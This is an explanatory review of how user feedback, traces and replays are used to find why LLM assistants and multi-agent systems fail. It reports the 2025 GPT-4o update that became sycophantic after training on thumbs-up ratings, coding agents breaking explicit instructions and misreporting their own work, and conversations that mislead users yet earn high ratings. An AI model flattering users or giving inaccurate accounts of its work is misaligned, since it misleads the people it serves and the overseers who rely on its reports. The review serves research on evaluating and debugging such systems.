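A complaint is usually about the result. When a customer tells a refund assistant "You refunded the wrong amount", the fault could be in its rewriter, planner or router, none of which the customer has seen. A thumbs-down on a long conversation is even vaguer, because it may not identify the reply that caused it.

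Reading the whole conversation does not always reveal why a system failed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently labeled 100 cases in which a developer objected to an agent's work. They agreed in 92% of cases on whether the problem was eventually resolved, but in only 65% on its cause. Locating the faulty step therefore has to be a separate task that uses the full trace as evidence.

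### Feedback in real conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback that users give without anyone asking for it. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, from WildChat and from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots. They counted a message as negative feedback if it rephrased the request, pointed out an error, corrected one or asked for missing information. (They call all of this implicit feedback, including outright corrections.)

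More than half of the later messages in the conversations contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. Feedback was hard to detect automatically. On full conversations, GPT-4o mini detected 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained some. GPT-4o mini is old, but any team that uses a model to count complaints should measure that model's error rates first.

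Praise was sometimes misleading too. Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. Training a system on this praise would make it more likely to break those rules.

#### Does the feedback help?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of negative feedback could improve a model. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers, either with the feedback or from the original request alone, and trained two small models on those answers. Including the feedback raised scores on a set of short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered scores on longer, harder questions in all four. The researchers concluded that the feedback is a noisy signal.

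Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the automated judges in such studies are partly at fault. They had models revise the answers in 1,000 real cases of negative feedback, with and without seeing the feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% with the feedback and 26% without it.

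They then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen3-8B's. Further analysis suggested that the judge favoured stylistic changes over substantive corrections.

These figures are rough. A model classified each problem as fixed or not, and its agreement with human annotators on the real conversations was poor (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The test also favours revisions made using the feedback, because it measures whether the answer addresses that feedback.

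A second experiment is more convincing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, so they knew exactly what needed fixing, and agreement with humans rose to 0.81. They also varied how much the feedback revealed:

| Feedback given to the model | Errors fixed, Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
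| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down alone is useful, but an explanation is more useful. The shop could follow each thumbs-down with one short question about what went wrong. Real customers' answers will be less reliable than the feedback in this experiment, which came from the model that had planted the errors.

Feedback can also be valid only for the person who gives it. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the original recipe wasn't wrong. A model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the classifications in a sample.

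#### Feedback to coding agents

The best recent data on agents comes from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They interrupted it in 4.5% of turns.

An LLM judge gave 87.5% of all sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, so much of the pushback seems to be ordinary steering on the way to an acceptable result, and the pushback rate of nearly half should not be read as a failure rate. The success scores may be too high, because the logs may leave out abandoned sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average score would fall from 73.2 to 51.2 if 30% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each scored zero.

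The logs also record what users did with the agents' code. Only 59.4% of it survived into the versions that developers saved, mainly because people decided not to keep the rest. This survival rate can be measured without user ratings, but it may be a poor guide to quality. Users kept more of the agents' work in sessions where agents wrote virtually all the saved code (65.0%) than in sessions where people and agents both contributed (55.9%). Yet the changes from the agent-written sessions also introduced about three times as many security warnings per line, according to an automated scanner. Users may have kept more code partly because they checked less of it.

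Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 coding sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for disagreements between developers and agents. A model proposed 29,896 cases, but a second check rejected almost half, often because the developer had never objected. Of the 16,118 that remained, 38% involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction and 23% involved an agent misreporting its own work. The method misses cases where developers discard the agent's work or fix it themselves without comment. Only 9.33% of the disagreements reached a visible resolution, so the conversation moving on to something else is weak evidence that the user was satisfied.

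### When ratings reward the wrong behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how user feedback contributed.

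OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored responses more likely. Several reward signals determine the score. The GPT‑4o update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, alongside changes to how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

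Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

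OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective warnings justified holding back an update with good scores. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard here because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter them, and its approval ratings will rise. The expert testers were a more independent check. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and let behavioural concerns block one even when the A/B results look good. However, it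 called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

#### Conversations that users may regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found a related pattern in ratings of Claude. The study looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't their own or act against their values. Examples include confirming a user's persecution story or writing every message the user sends to a partner. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

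The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than average.

Ratings varied more when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. When they had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, ratings were well below average. The researchers often identified these last cases by an expression of regret, which partly explains the low ratings. The false-belief cases are more informative, because those users mostly kept their beliefs and had no reason to complain.

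The study can't show that the harmful content caused the high ratings. People choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Still, if users had noticed and disliked this behaviour, their ratings should have been lower.

### From a complaint to a regression test

Ratings are therefore a poor measure of how often a system fails, but a single complaint can lead to a lasting test. Most customers who receive an extra $40 will say nothing. But suppose the lamp customer writes back: "You refunded both lamps. Do I have to return the good one?"

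1. **Complaint.** The shop stores the message with the identifier of the original run. At this stage it is a reason to investigate, and nobody has yet established that the refund was wrong.
2. **Trace.** A developer retrieves the run, including the customer's first message, the order record as it stood at the time, and the versions of the prompts and the refund policy. Finding the faulty step can wait, because a check on the amount paid doesn't depend on it.
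3. **Human label.** A member of staff reads the policy and decides that the right amount was $40. They write down the reason: "one of two items damaged, refund the unit price". They also check other refunds on orders with several identical items, since those customers may not have written in.
4. **New assertion.** The developer adds a check that the refund is at most the unit price times the number of damaged items. It should fail the $80 payment and pass a corrected one of $40. It should also pass an $80 refund to a customer whose two lamps both broke, which a cruder rule against refunding the whole line would block.
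5. **Regression test.** The shop saves the request, the order and the expected payment as a test case, along with the case of two broken lamps. It runs both whenever someone changes a model, a prompt or the policy.

The human label has to come before the assertion because a generated test can preserve the bug. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) studied this in ordinary software by planting 60,780 faults in 145 past code changes, having models write tests for the faulty versions, and accepting the tests unchecked. Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults ended up with a test that required the faulty behaviour, which was more common than a test that exposed the fault. In the lamp case, a model that read only the trace could write a test that expects $80.

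*Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) describes a tool that builds tests from recorded traffic. The tool's developers found that checks on timestamps, list order or whole responses often fail because of normal variation, so they check only stable fields that matter to the business. For the refund, those would be the order number and the amount, but not the wording of the apology, which can vary.

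The shop should run each test case many times after a fix, since an error that occurs in 30% of runs has about a 17% chance of not appearing in five runs in a row.

Evidence supports several parts of this loop. EvalGen and SPADE show that a modest number of labels can help select assertions, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that specific feedback helps a model correct an answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a permanent test suite that includes previously observed failures, but reports no measured benefit.

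No published study seems to follow complaints through the whole loop and measure whether the same failures become rarer. Such a study could apply the loop to randomly chosen types of complaint and handle the others by editing the prompt alone. It would have to count later failures in a random sample of runs, because customers might stop complaining even if the failures continued.

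## Finding the cause of a failure by reading the trace

A regression test shows whether a fix worked, but someone first has to decide what to fix. The simplest way is to read the trace of the failed run and identify the step that went wrong. This can take a person half an hour per trace, so researchers have tried using models instead. The models' scores have risen quickly, but researchers define the faulty step differently, and on some benchmarks a program can find it without following the run.

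### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, let τ be the original run, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run after someone corrects step t. The decisive step is then

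t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : every continuation of the run after step t fails }

These definitions can give different answers. Suppose the shop adds a checker to its original refund workflow. The checker reads the customer's first message and the order record, then approves or rejects the payment. If it approves, code makes the payment immediately. The lamp run now has six steps:

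| Step | Component | What it did | Would correcting it lead to a $40 refund? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query rewriter | Left out the undamaged lamp | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Planner | Chose to refund the whole line | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Tool router | Proposed $80 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Checker | Approved $80 | Yes | No |
| 5 | Payment tool | Paid $80 as instructed | No | No |
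| 6 | Reply writer | Reported the $80 refund | No | No |

Correcting any of the first four steps would have prevented the failure, so Zhang and colleagues' decisive step is step 1, the rewriter's omission. Chen and colleagues' decisive step is step 4, because the checker could still have rejected the payment there, and failure became inevitable only when it approved the $80.

The choice of definition matters when a shop counts decisive steps over many runs to see which component needs work. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the checker would never appear in the count, because it can only miss a mistake that an earlier component already made. Chen and colleagues' definition would instead leave the rewriter out of the count, since the checker always has a chance to catch the rewriter's omissions.

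Both definitions are also harder to apply than they look. Zhang and colleagues assume that the steps after a correction change "accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make a harmless early slip decisive, because correcting it would also remove any serious mistake later in the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the run continue from the corrected step.

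A different problem with Chen and colleagues' formula is that models' outputs are partly random, so almost any run could recover by luck until something irreversible happens. In practice, the researchers also ask whose job it was to catch the mistake. If a later component is explicitly responsible for checking, the decisive step is the one where it fails to do so. The original lamp run had no checker, so the decisive step would be the rewriter's under this rule but the router's under the formula, because the router was the last component that could have prevented the payment.

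### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs have five to ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Answering the questions requires actions such as searching the web and reading files.

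Three experts divided the runs among themselves and spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling them, or about 27 minutes per run. Each marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain, and the experts disagreed about some of these. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then reviewed one another's labels.

The labels don't follow the formal definition closely. Annotators were instructed to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then one of that agent's steps. They had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. The labels are also expert judgements that nobody tested by rerunning the systems with the mistakes corrected. In the six-step lamp run, an annotator who thought the checker's approval was the most serious mistake would choose step 4, although the formal definition gives step 1.

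#### Three ways to prompt a model

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods of using a model to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. In all-at-once prompting, the model reads the whole log and names both. In step-by-step prompting, the model sees the log gradually and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, the model chooses the half of the log that it thinks contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains.

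These are the average results for GPT-4o over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step | Tokens per hand-built run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | none |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |

The best accuracies, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. Seeing the whole log at once helped GPT-4o compare agents, but it found the exact step more often when it read the log step by step. Step-by-step prompting uses many tokens because each call includes the whole log so far, and the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

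The paper reports that all-at-once prompting did worse than chance at finding the step, but that result depends on a doubtful baseline. The paper estimates that a random guess would be right 19.1% of the time on the algorithm-generated runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculate 12.0% for those runs, which average 8.7 steps. With their figure, all-at-once prompting did about as well as chance.

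All three methods did much worse on long runs, and almost never found the right step in runs of 93 to 130 steps. Reasoning models did not reliably help. On the hand-built system, step-by-step accuracy was 7.9% with GPT-4o, 13.8% with OpenAI's o1 and 6.9% with DeepSeek R1.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In the Magentic-One runs, all three methods attributed failures to the web-browsing agent most often, as did the human annotators. This kind of count can be right even when many individual answers are wrong, and it may be all a developer needs to choose which component to work on next.

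### What complete traces add

Who&When's logs record what each agent produced, but not everything it received. In the lamp run, the output "Refund the desk lamp line" doesn't show whether the planner received the customer's first message. It may have received the message and overlooked the undamaged lamp, or it may have received only the rewritten request, from which the rewriter had already removed that detail. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, developers can't reliably find the cause from outputs alone.

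The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from three systems, including a coding agent. It records the full input to each step, along with the system's prompts, tools and design. Three annotators labelled the component and step responsible for each failure. Before any discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step.

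The most accurate method that only read the traces used GPT-4o as an agent that could open individual steps and inspect them. Chen and colleagues removed information from the traces to see what it needed:

| Information in the trace | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system information | 57% | 23% |
| No step inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

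Complete traces raised step accuracy by a relative 76%. That is a good reason for developers to log the inputs to every model call, which they can do without changing the system. For these figures, the method was also given the correct answer or test result. Without it, step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

Early mistakes were still hard to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later step fails, whereas a late mistake often leaves visible evidence, such as conflicting search results.

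#### Higher scores in 2026

Scores on the original Who&When runs have risen too. Among the published results that Naagarajan and Streif collected, RAFFLES had the best step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs, at 51.6%, and CHIEF had the best on the hand-built ones, at 29.3%. Liao and colleagues report improving on the previous best by 4.40 and 3.45 percentage points. If they were comparing with those two results, their method reaches about 56% and 33%.

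The EMFA method starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards. It maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It looks separately for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without progress. This leaves up to four candidate steps, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. EMFA also has built-in rules for assigning responsibility, such as when to blame a plan's author and when to blame the agent that carried it out. Some of its gain may come from rules that match the habits of Who&When's three annotators.

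Trained models can score higher. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model to combine evidence about each step with evidence about the agent that took it. On TracerTraj, another benchmark, it found the step that caused the failure in 63.3% of cases, compared with 20.5% for all-at-once prompting. But TracerTraj's labels come from an automated process that planted some of the faults, and a trained model can learn to recognise planted faults without understanding the run.

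### Classifying failures instead of locating them

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, classifies failures by type instead of by where they started. According to Huo and colleagues, its classification, MAST, has 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 traces. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe its three groups in *MAESTRO*. System design issues include bad configuration and poor use of resources. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in information flow between agents. Task verification failures occur when checks are too weak to catch a problem.

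The six-step lamp run fits two of these groups, because the rewriter dropped a detail that the others needed and the checker missed the resulting error. A developer can record both without deciding which matters more. The categories carry over from one run to another better than step numbers do. In MAESTRO, Ma and colleagues ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly under controlled conditions and found that the pattern of interactions stayed stable while the order of calls varied. A developer could therefore look for "the checker approved a wrong amount" in the next run, where step 14 may be a different call.

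The main limit of MAST is that its labels apply to whole runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) points out that MAST can't be used to test whether a method finds the faulty step. A label such as "weak verification" also leaves a developer with several prompts to inspect.

Another problem is that errors are common in successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) built a separate classification from 3,211 failed debates, in which several models answer a question and revise their answers over multiple rounds. A model that could not see the outcome then labelled 500 successful debates, and 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Models stuck with a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful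 ones.

Reasoning errors were just as frequent when the system succeeded, so a team that classified only its failures would mistake them for a major cause. Classifying a sample of successful runs would correct this. People also seem able to apply such categories fairly consistently. On 200 failed debates, the overlap between the labels from Pitre and colleagues' annotators was 0.82 out of 1 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed ones.

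Newer tools write the categories automatically. *ProbeAgent* (2026) derived 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, such as an agent planning an action but not carrying it out. Descriptions this specific could be turned into assertions fairly easily. But each covers little more than two failures on average, so they are less useful for seeing which problems are widespread.

### Finding the labelled step without following the run

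Suppose an agent gives up in 90 of 100 failed runs, and the annotators label the last step as decisive in all 90. A program that always answers "the last step" would be right 90% of the time without reading a single trace. Naagarajan and Streif show that something close to this happens on some benchmarks.

They collected failed runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and looked for the earliest database change that made the correct final state unreachable. In the six-step lamp run, that would be the payment at step 5, which is a third answer to the same question. They could verify such a step by replaying the runs in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail.

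In the other 530 failures, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach. Because no action had ruined the run, the researchers adopted the convention of labelling the point where the agent gave up, such as its handover to a person. These labels therefore fall at or near the end of the run.

They then tested the rule "always name the last step" on a separate set of 257 failures. The final column shows the best method that read the runs without knowing the convention:

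| Agent | Tasks | Failures | Always naming the last step | Best method that read the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retail | 110 | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Airline | 34 | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Airline | 39 | 67% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Airline | 27 | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Airline | 47 | 15% | 32% |

The rule was right 67% to 96% of the time for the three groups where agents mostly gave up. It did much worse on the Qwen runs, where harmful changes were more common. On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best positional rule scored 44%, about the same as random guessing (42.5%). Random guessing did this well because many of the runs were very short.

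Much of the apparent error on these runs was a disagreement about definitions, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that an LLM judge misunderstood the run. Judges tend to look for an early root cause, but the label marks the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained this convention to one judge, Mistral Small 24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller Llama model's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger model's.

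#### Positional lift

To correct for this, Naagarajan and Streif subtract what a method could score from position alone:

L = Acc(method) − Acc(best positional rule)

Each candidate rule always names the same position, either the first, middle or last step. To avoid choosing a rule that only happens to fit, they select the best one on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over many such splits. They then test whether the lift could be due to chance, correcting for multiple comparisons when they test many methods. The calculation needs only the labelled steps and the lengths of the runs, so anyone can apply it to an existing benchmark.

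On Who&When, always naming the first step scores 15.9% for the algorithm-generated runs, and always naming the last scores 12.1% for the hand-built ones. Here are the published results with their lifts in percentage points. An asterisk means that the 95% interval excludes zero:

| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Lift | Hand-built runs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7* | 27.6% | +15.5* |
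| AgenTracer-8B | 42.9% | +27.0* | 20.7% | +8.6 |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2* | 17.2% | +5.1 |
| CHIEF | not listed | | 29.3% | +17.2* |
| Best original prompting method | 25.4% | +9.5 | 8.6% | −3.4 |

Several specialised systems therefore use information beyond where labels tend to fall, but there is no clear evidence that the original prompting methods do. A slightly better positional rule, always naming the second step, scores 26.0% on the algorithm-generated runs. That is above the original methods' best result of 25.4% but well below RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT.

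Naagarajan and Streif also ran 30 combinations of method and benchmark themselves. Six had a significant lift, all of them judges looking for the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. None of the methods they ran on agent traces had a significant lift, but those judges were mostly small or old models, so this is weak evidence of what a current frontier model could do.

#### Clues within a single step

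Positional lift can't detect other shortcuts. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found one in Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When. Who&When Pro's 12,326 failed runs were made by planting one error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping those that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026), so every failure should have a known cause.

Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that classified each step of a run separately, so it couldn't detect that an agent claimed to have a book it had never found. It still identified the planted error in all 311 runs of an agent that plays a text-based household game, and in 95.2% of another agent's runs. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found the error in 58.8% of the household runs.

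A step's position was little help in locating the error in those household runs. A rule that always named the last step or the one before it, whichever worked better on other runs, was right in only two of the 311, so subtracting its score would barely reduce the classifier's 100%. But the classifier had learned to recognise the wording of planted errors, which would not help a developer with an ordinary bug.

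Another clue in the same runs was that the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained two open models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they filled in the missing reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most 9.

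That result is a reason to be cautious about other trained models, including ASCon, though Xu and Gao did not test ASCon or TracerTraj. A developer considering such a model should try it on naturally occurring failures.

On a third benchmark, AFTraj, the better method depended on whether the failures were planted or natural. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, and a classifier that saw only the current turn each found the first faulty turn in 82 of 163 runs, but both were right on only 36 runs. The classifier did better on planted errors (65.7% to 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 did better on errors the agents made themselves (54.5% to 20.0%). The planted and natural failures came largely from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Still, reading the whole run appears to help with natural failures, which are the ones developers have to fix.

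Small differences between strong judges are also hard to interpret. In *CatchBench* (2026), a frontier model scored highest of the eight judges at locating errors, but 126 cases were too few to separate it clearly from the other leading judges.

#### Detecting failures without labels

Naagarajan and Streif applied the same reasoning to detecting failed runs. Failed runs are often longer, so a detector should beat one that only measures length. Their detector uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It records their average and spread over successful runs, measures how far each step of a new run departs from them, and scores the run by its most unusual step.

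On 660 τ-bench runs, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length and 0.716 for the number of steps. It needs no examples of failure, but it needs known successes and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. Its AUROC fell to 0.624 on failures without any tool error. False alarms are the bigger obstacle. If 5% of runs fail and the team accepts flagging 10% of good runs, only a quarter of the flagged runs would be actual failures, even with a version that adds two other signals. The detector could still help staff choose which runs to read first.

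### Whether a failure has a single cause

Blaming a single cause is easiest to justify when a run contains one irreversible mistake. If an agent deletes the wrong customer's order, and nothing before that had put the goal out of reach, most people would name the deletion. Planted errors are similar, because the run succeeded until someone changed one step. An explicit rule also helps people agree. Chen and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha of 0.64 on the exact step before they discussed their answers, even though the runs were long. A single answer is also convenient, because a developer has to start somewhere.

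In and colleagues argue that many failures have several reasonable explanations. They asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs, and the experts differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. They disagreed partly because they expected the system to take different routes. If an agent writes code to answer a question, an expert who expected a web search may see the first line of code as the mistake, while another may see nothing wrong until the code gives a bad result.

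This is consistent with the agreement that Chen and colleagues measured. Their annotators had a rule and had to choose one step, whereas In and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance on perspective. The comparison suggests that a rule can create much of the agreement, but it can't show that the rule picks out the most useful step to repair.

Many runs in other benchmarks also have more than one candidate cause. TRAIL, a set of 148 traces described in *CatchBench*, has 841 labelled errors, or between five and six per trace on average. Even when the errors are planted, a run can have several acceptable answers, as *DeFA* (2026) notes of some Who&When Pro runs.

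In and colleagues go further and argue that models seemed bad at attribution only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the steps that different experts had chosen. That is encouraging, but a test that accepts several answers and allows several attempts is also easier to pass by guessing. Positional lift would need to be adjusted for this before such scores could be compared with older ones.

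On this evidence, some failures have a well-defined decisive step, while for the rest the choice of step is a convention. The proportion depends heavily on the system. Naagarajan and Streif could verify a decisive step in 87% of one agent's failures on simulated telecom support, but in only 8% of a coding agent's failures. If a benchmark reports one accuracy figure for both kinds of failure, that figure mixes the ability to find a cause with the ability to guess the annotators' rule.

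For debugging, the alternative from In and colleagues is more practical. They rank steps by the share of experts who marked them, so a developer can start with the step that everyone considers a mistake and keep the others as possibilities. A shop could rank steps the same way using several model readings of a complete trace. For the six-step lamp run, the list would probably include both the rewriter's omission and the checker's approval, and the shop might well want to repair both. As Yoon and Kim showed with their router, the component with the most blame isn't always the one a particular repair will help, so each entry on the list is a hypothesis to test by changing that step and running the system again.

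## Finding the cause of a failure by replaying the run

A developer can replay a run by changing the step they suspect caused the failure and letting the system continue from there. *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging multi-agent systems, uses replays like this, treating attribution as "a hypothesis to be tested".

Suppose the shop suspects the planner in the six-step lamp run, because it chose to refund the whole line. A replay could go like this:

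1. During the original run, software records every request to a model or tool, the result, and the order in which they happened.
2. Later, the software restarts the assistant with the same message, order record and settings. When the assistant calls the query rewriter's model, the software returns the recorded rewrite instead of asking for a new one.
3. At the planner's step, the developer replaces the original plan with "Refund one desk lamp".
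4. The router, checker, payment tool and reply writer run live from there. The developer repeats this several times, because model outputs vary.
5. The developer counts how often the payment is $40.

The restarted run has to match the record up to the changed step. SymTrace, a replay tool from *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compares each new request with the recorded one and stops at the first mismatch. Other tools either repeat the recorded actions in a simulated environment that always responds the same way, or restore a saved snapshot of the machine.

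### Why a replay needs a placebo

Even if four of five replays with the new plan end in a $40 refund, the planner may not have caused the failure, because the checker runs live in each replay and might have caught the $80 error this time even with the old plan. To find out, the developer can run placebo replays, which return to the same step, keep the original action and continue as before. If three of five placebo replays also end in a $40 refund, the new plan improved the success rate by 20 percentage points, not 80.

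*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) shows how much difference a placebo can make. The researchers first looked for flawed steps in 1,828 runs from nine combinations of system and benchmark. An LLM judge found at least one flawed step in 75.2% of failed runs, but also in 54.3% of successful ones. Agents often noticed their own mistakes or worked around them, and some runs succeeded despite uncorrected mistakes. Finding a flawed step in a failed run therefore doesn't show that it caused the failure.

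Huang and colleagues then took 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations and replayed them from their flawed steps. They either kept the original step or replaced it with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the shares of failed runs that succeeded after the replay:

| System | Benchmark | Placebo | Correction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 |
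| MathChat | MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 |
| ChatDev | MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 |
| MathChat | OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 |
| MathChat | GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 |
| Magentic-One | GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 |
| MrlX | BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 |

On GSMPlus, a set of math problems, the corrections seemed to rescue almost half of the failures, but the placebo rescued 42.1%. This difference is within the margin of error, as are the differences in the next two rows of the table.

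Placebo replays can also turn successes into failures. Huang and colleagues replayed 50 successful runs from each combination, and only 36.7% of the Magentic-One runs succeeded again when the flawed step stayed the same. A single rerun of such a system therefore provides very little evidence about any one step.

Some of the large gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, may have come from Gemini's corrections adding knowledge that the systems lacked, since most of the systems in this experiment ran at least partly on Qwen3.6-27B. Having Gemini rewrite some steps that had no flaw would show how much of the gain came from this added knowledge.

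### Repairing a run or just trying again

Many repair methods restart a failed task from the beginning, so it is hard to know whether they fixed anything. Luan and colleagues tested this with SymFail, a collection of 536 failed runs from 200 web tasks. Each task was attempted once with each of the multi-agent frameworks AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Three annotators independently marked the earliest step where a repair seemed possible, and a fourth made the final choice. The three initially agreed in 73.9% of cases.

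Luan and colleagues first measured how often they could reproduce the same failure. Full reruns reproduced it in 67.97% of attempts, compared with 80.78% for SymTrace, which kept the recorded history up to the marked step. In most cases SymTrace could reuse only two or three recorded steps, and its advantage was about 10 percentage points. When it could reuse nine or more, the advantage was about 26 points.

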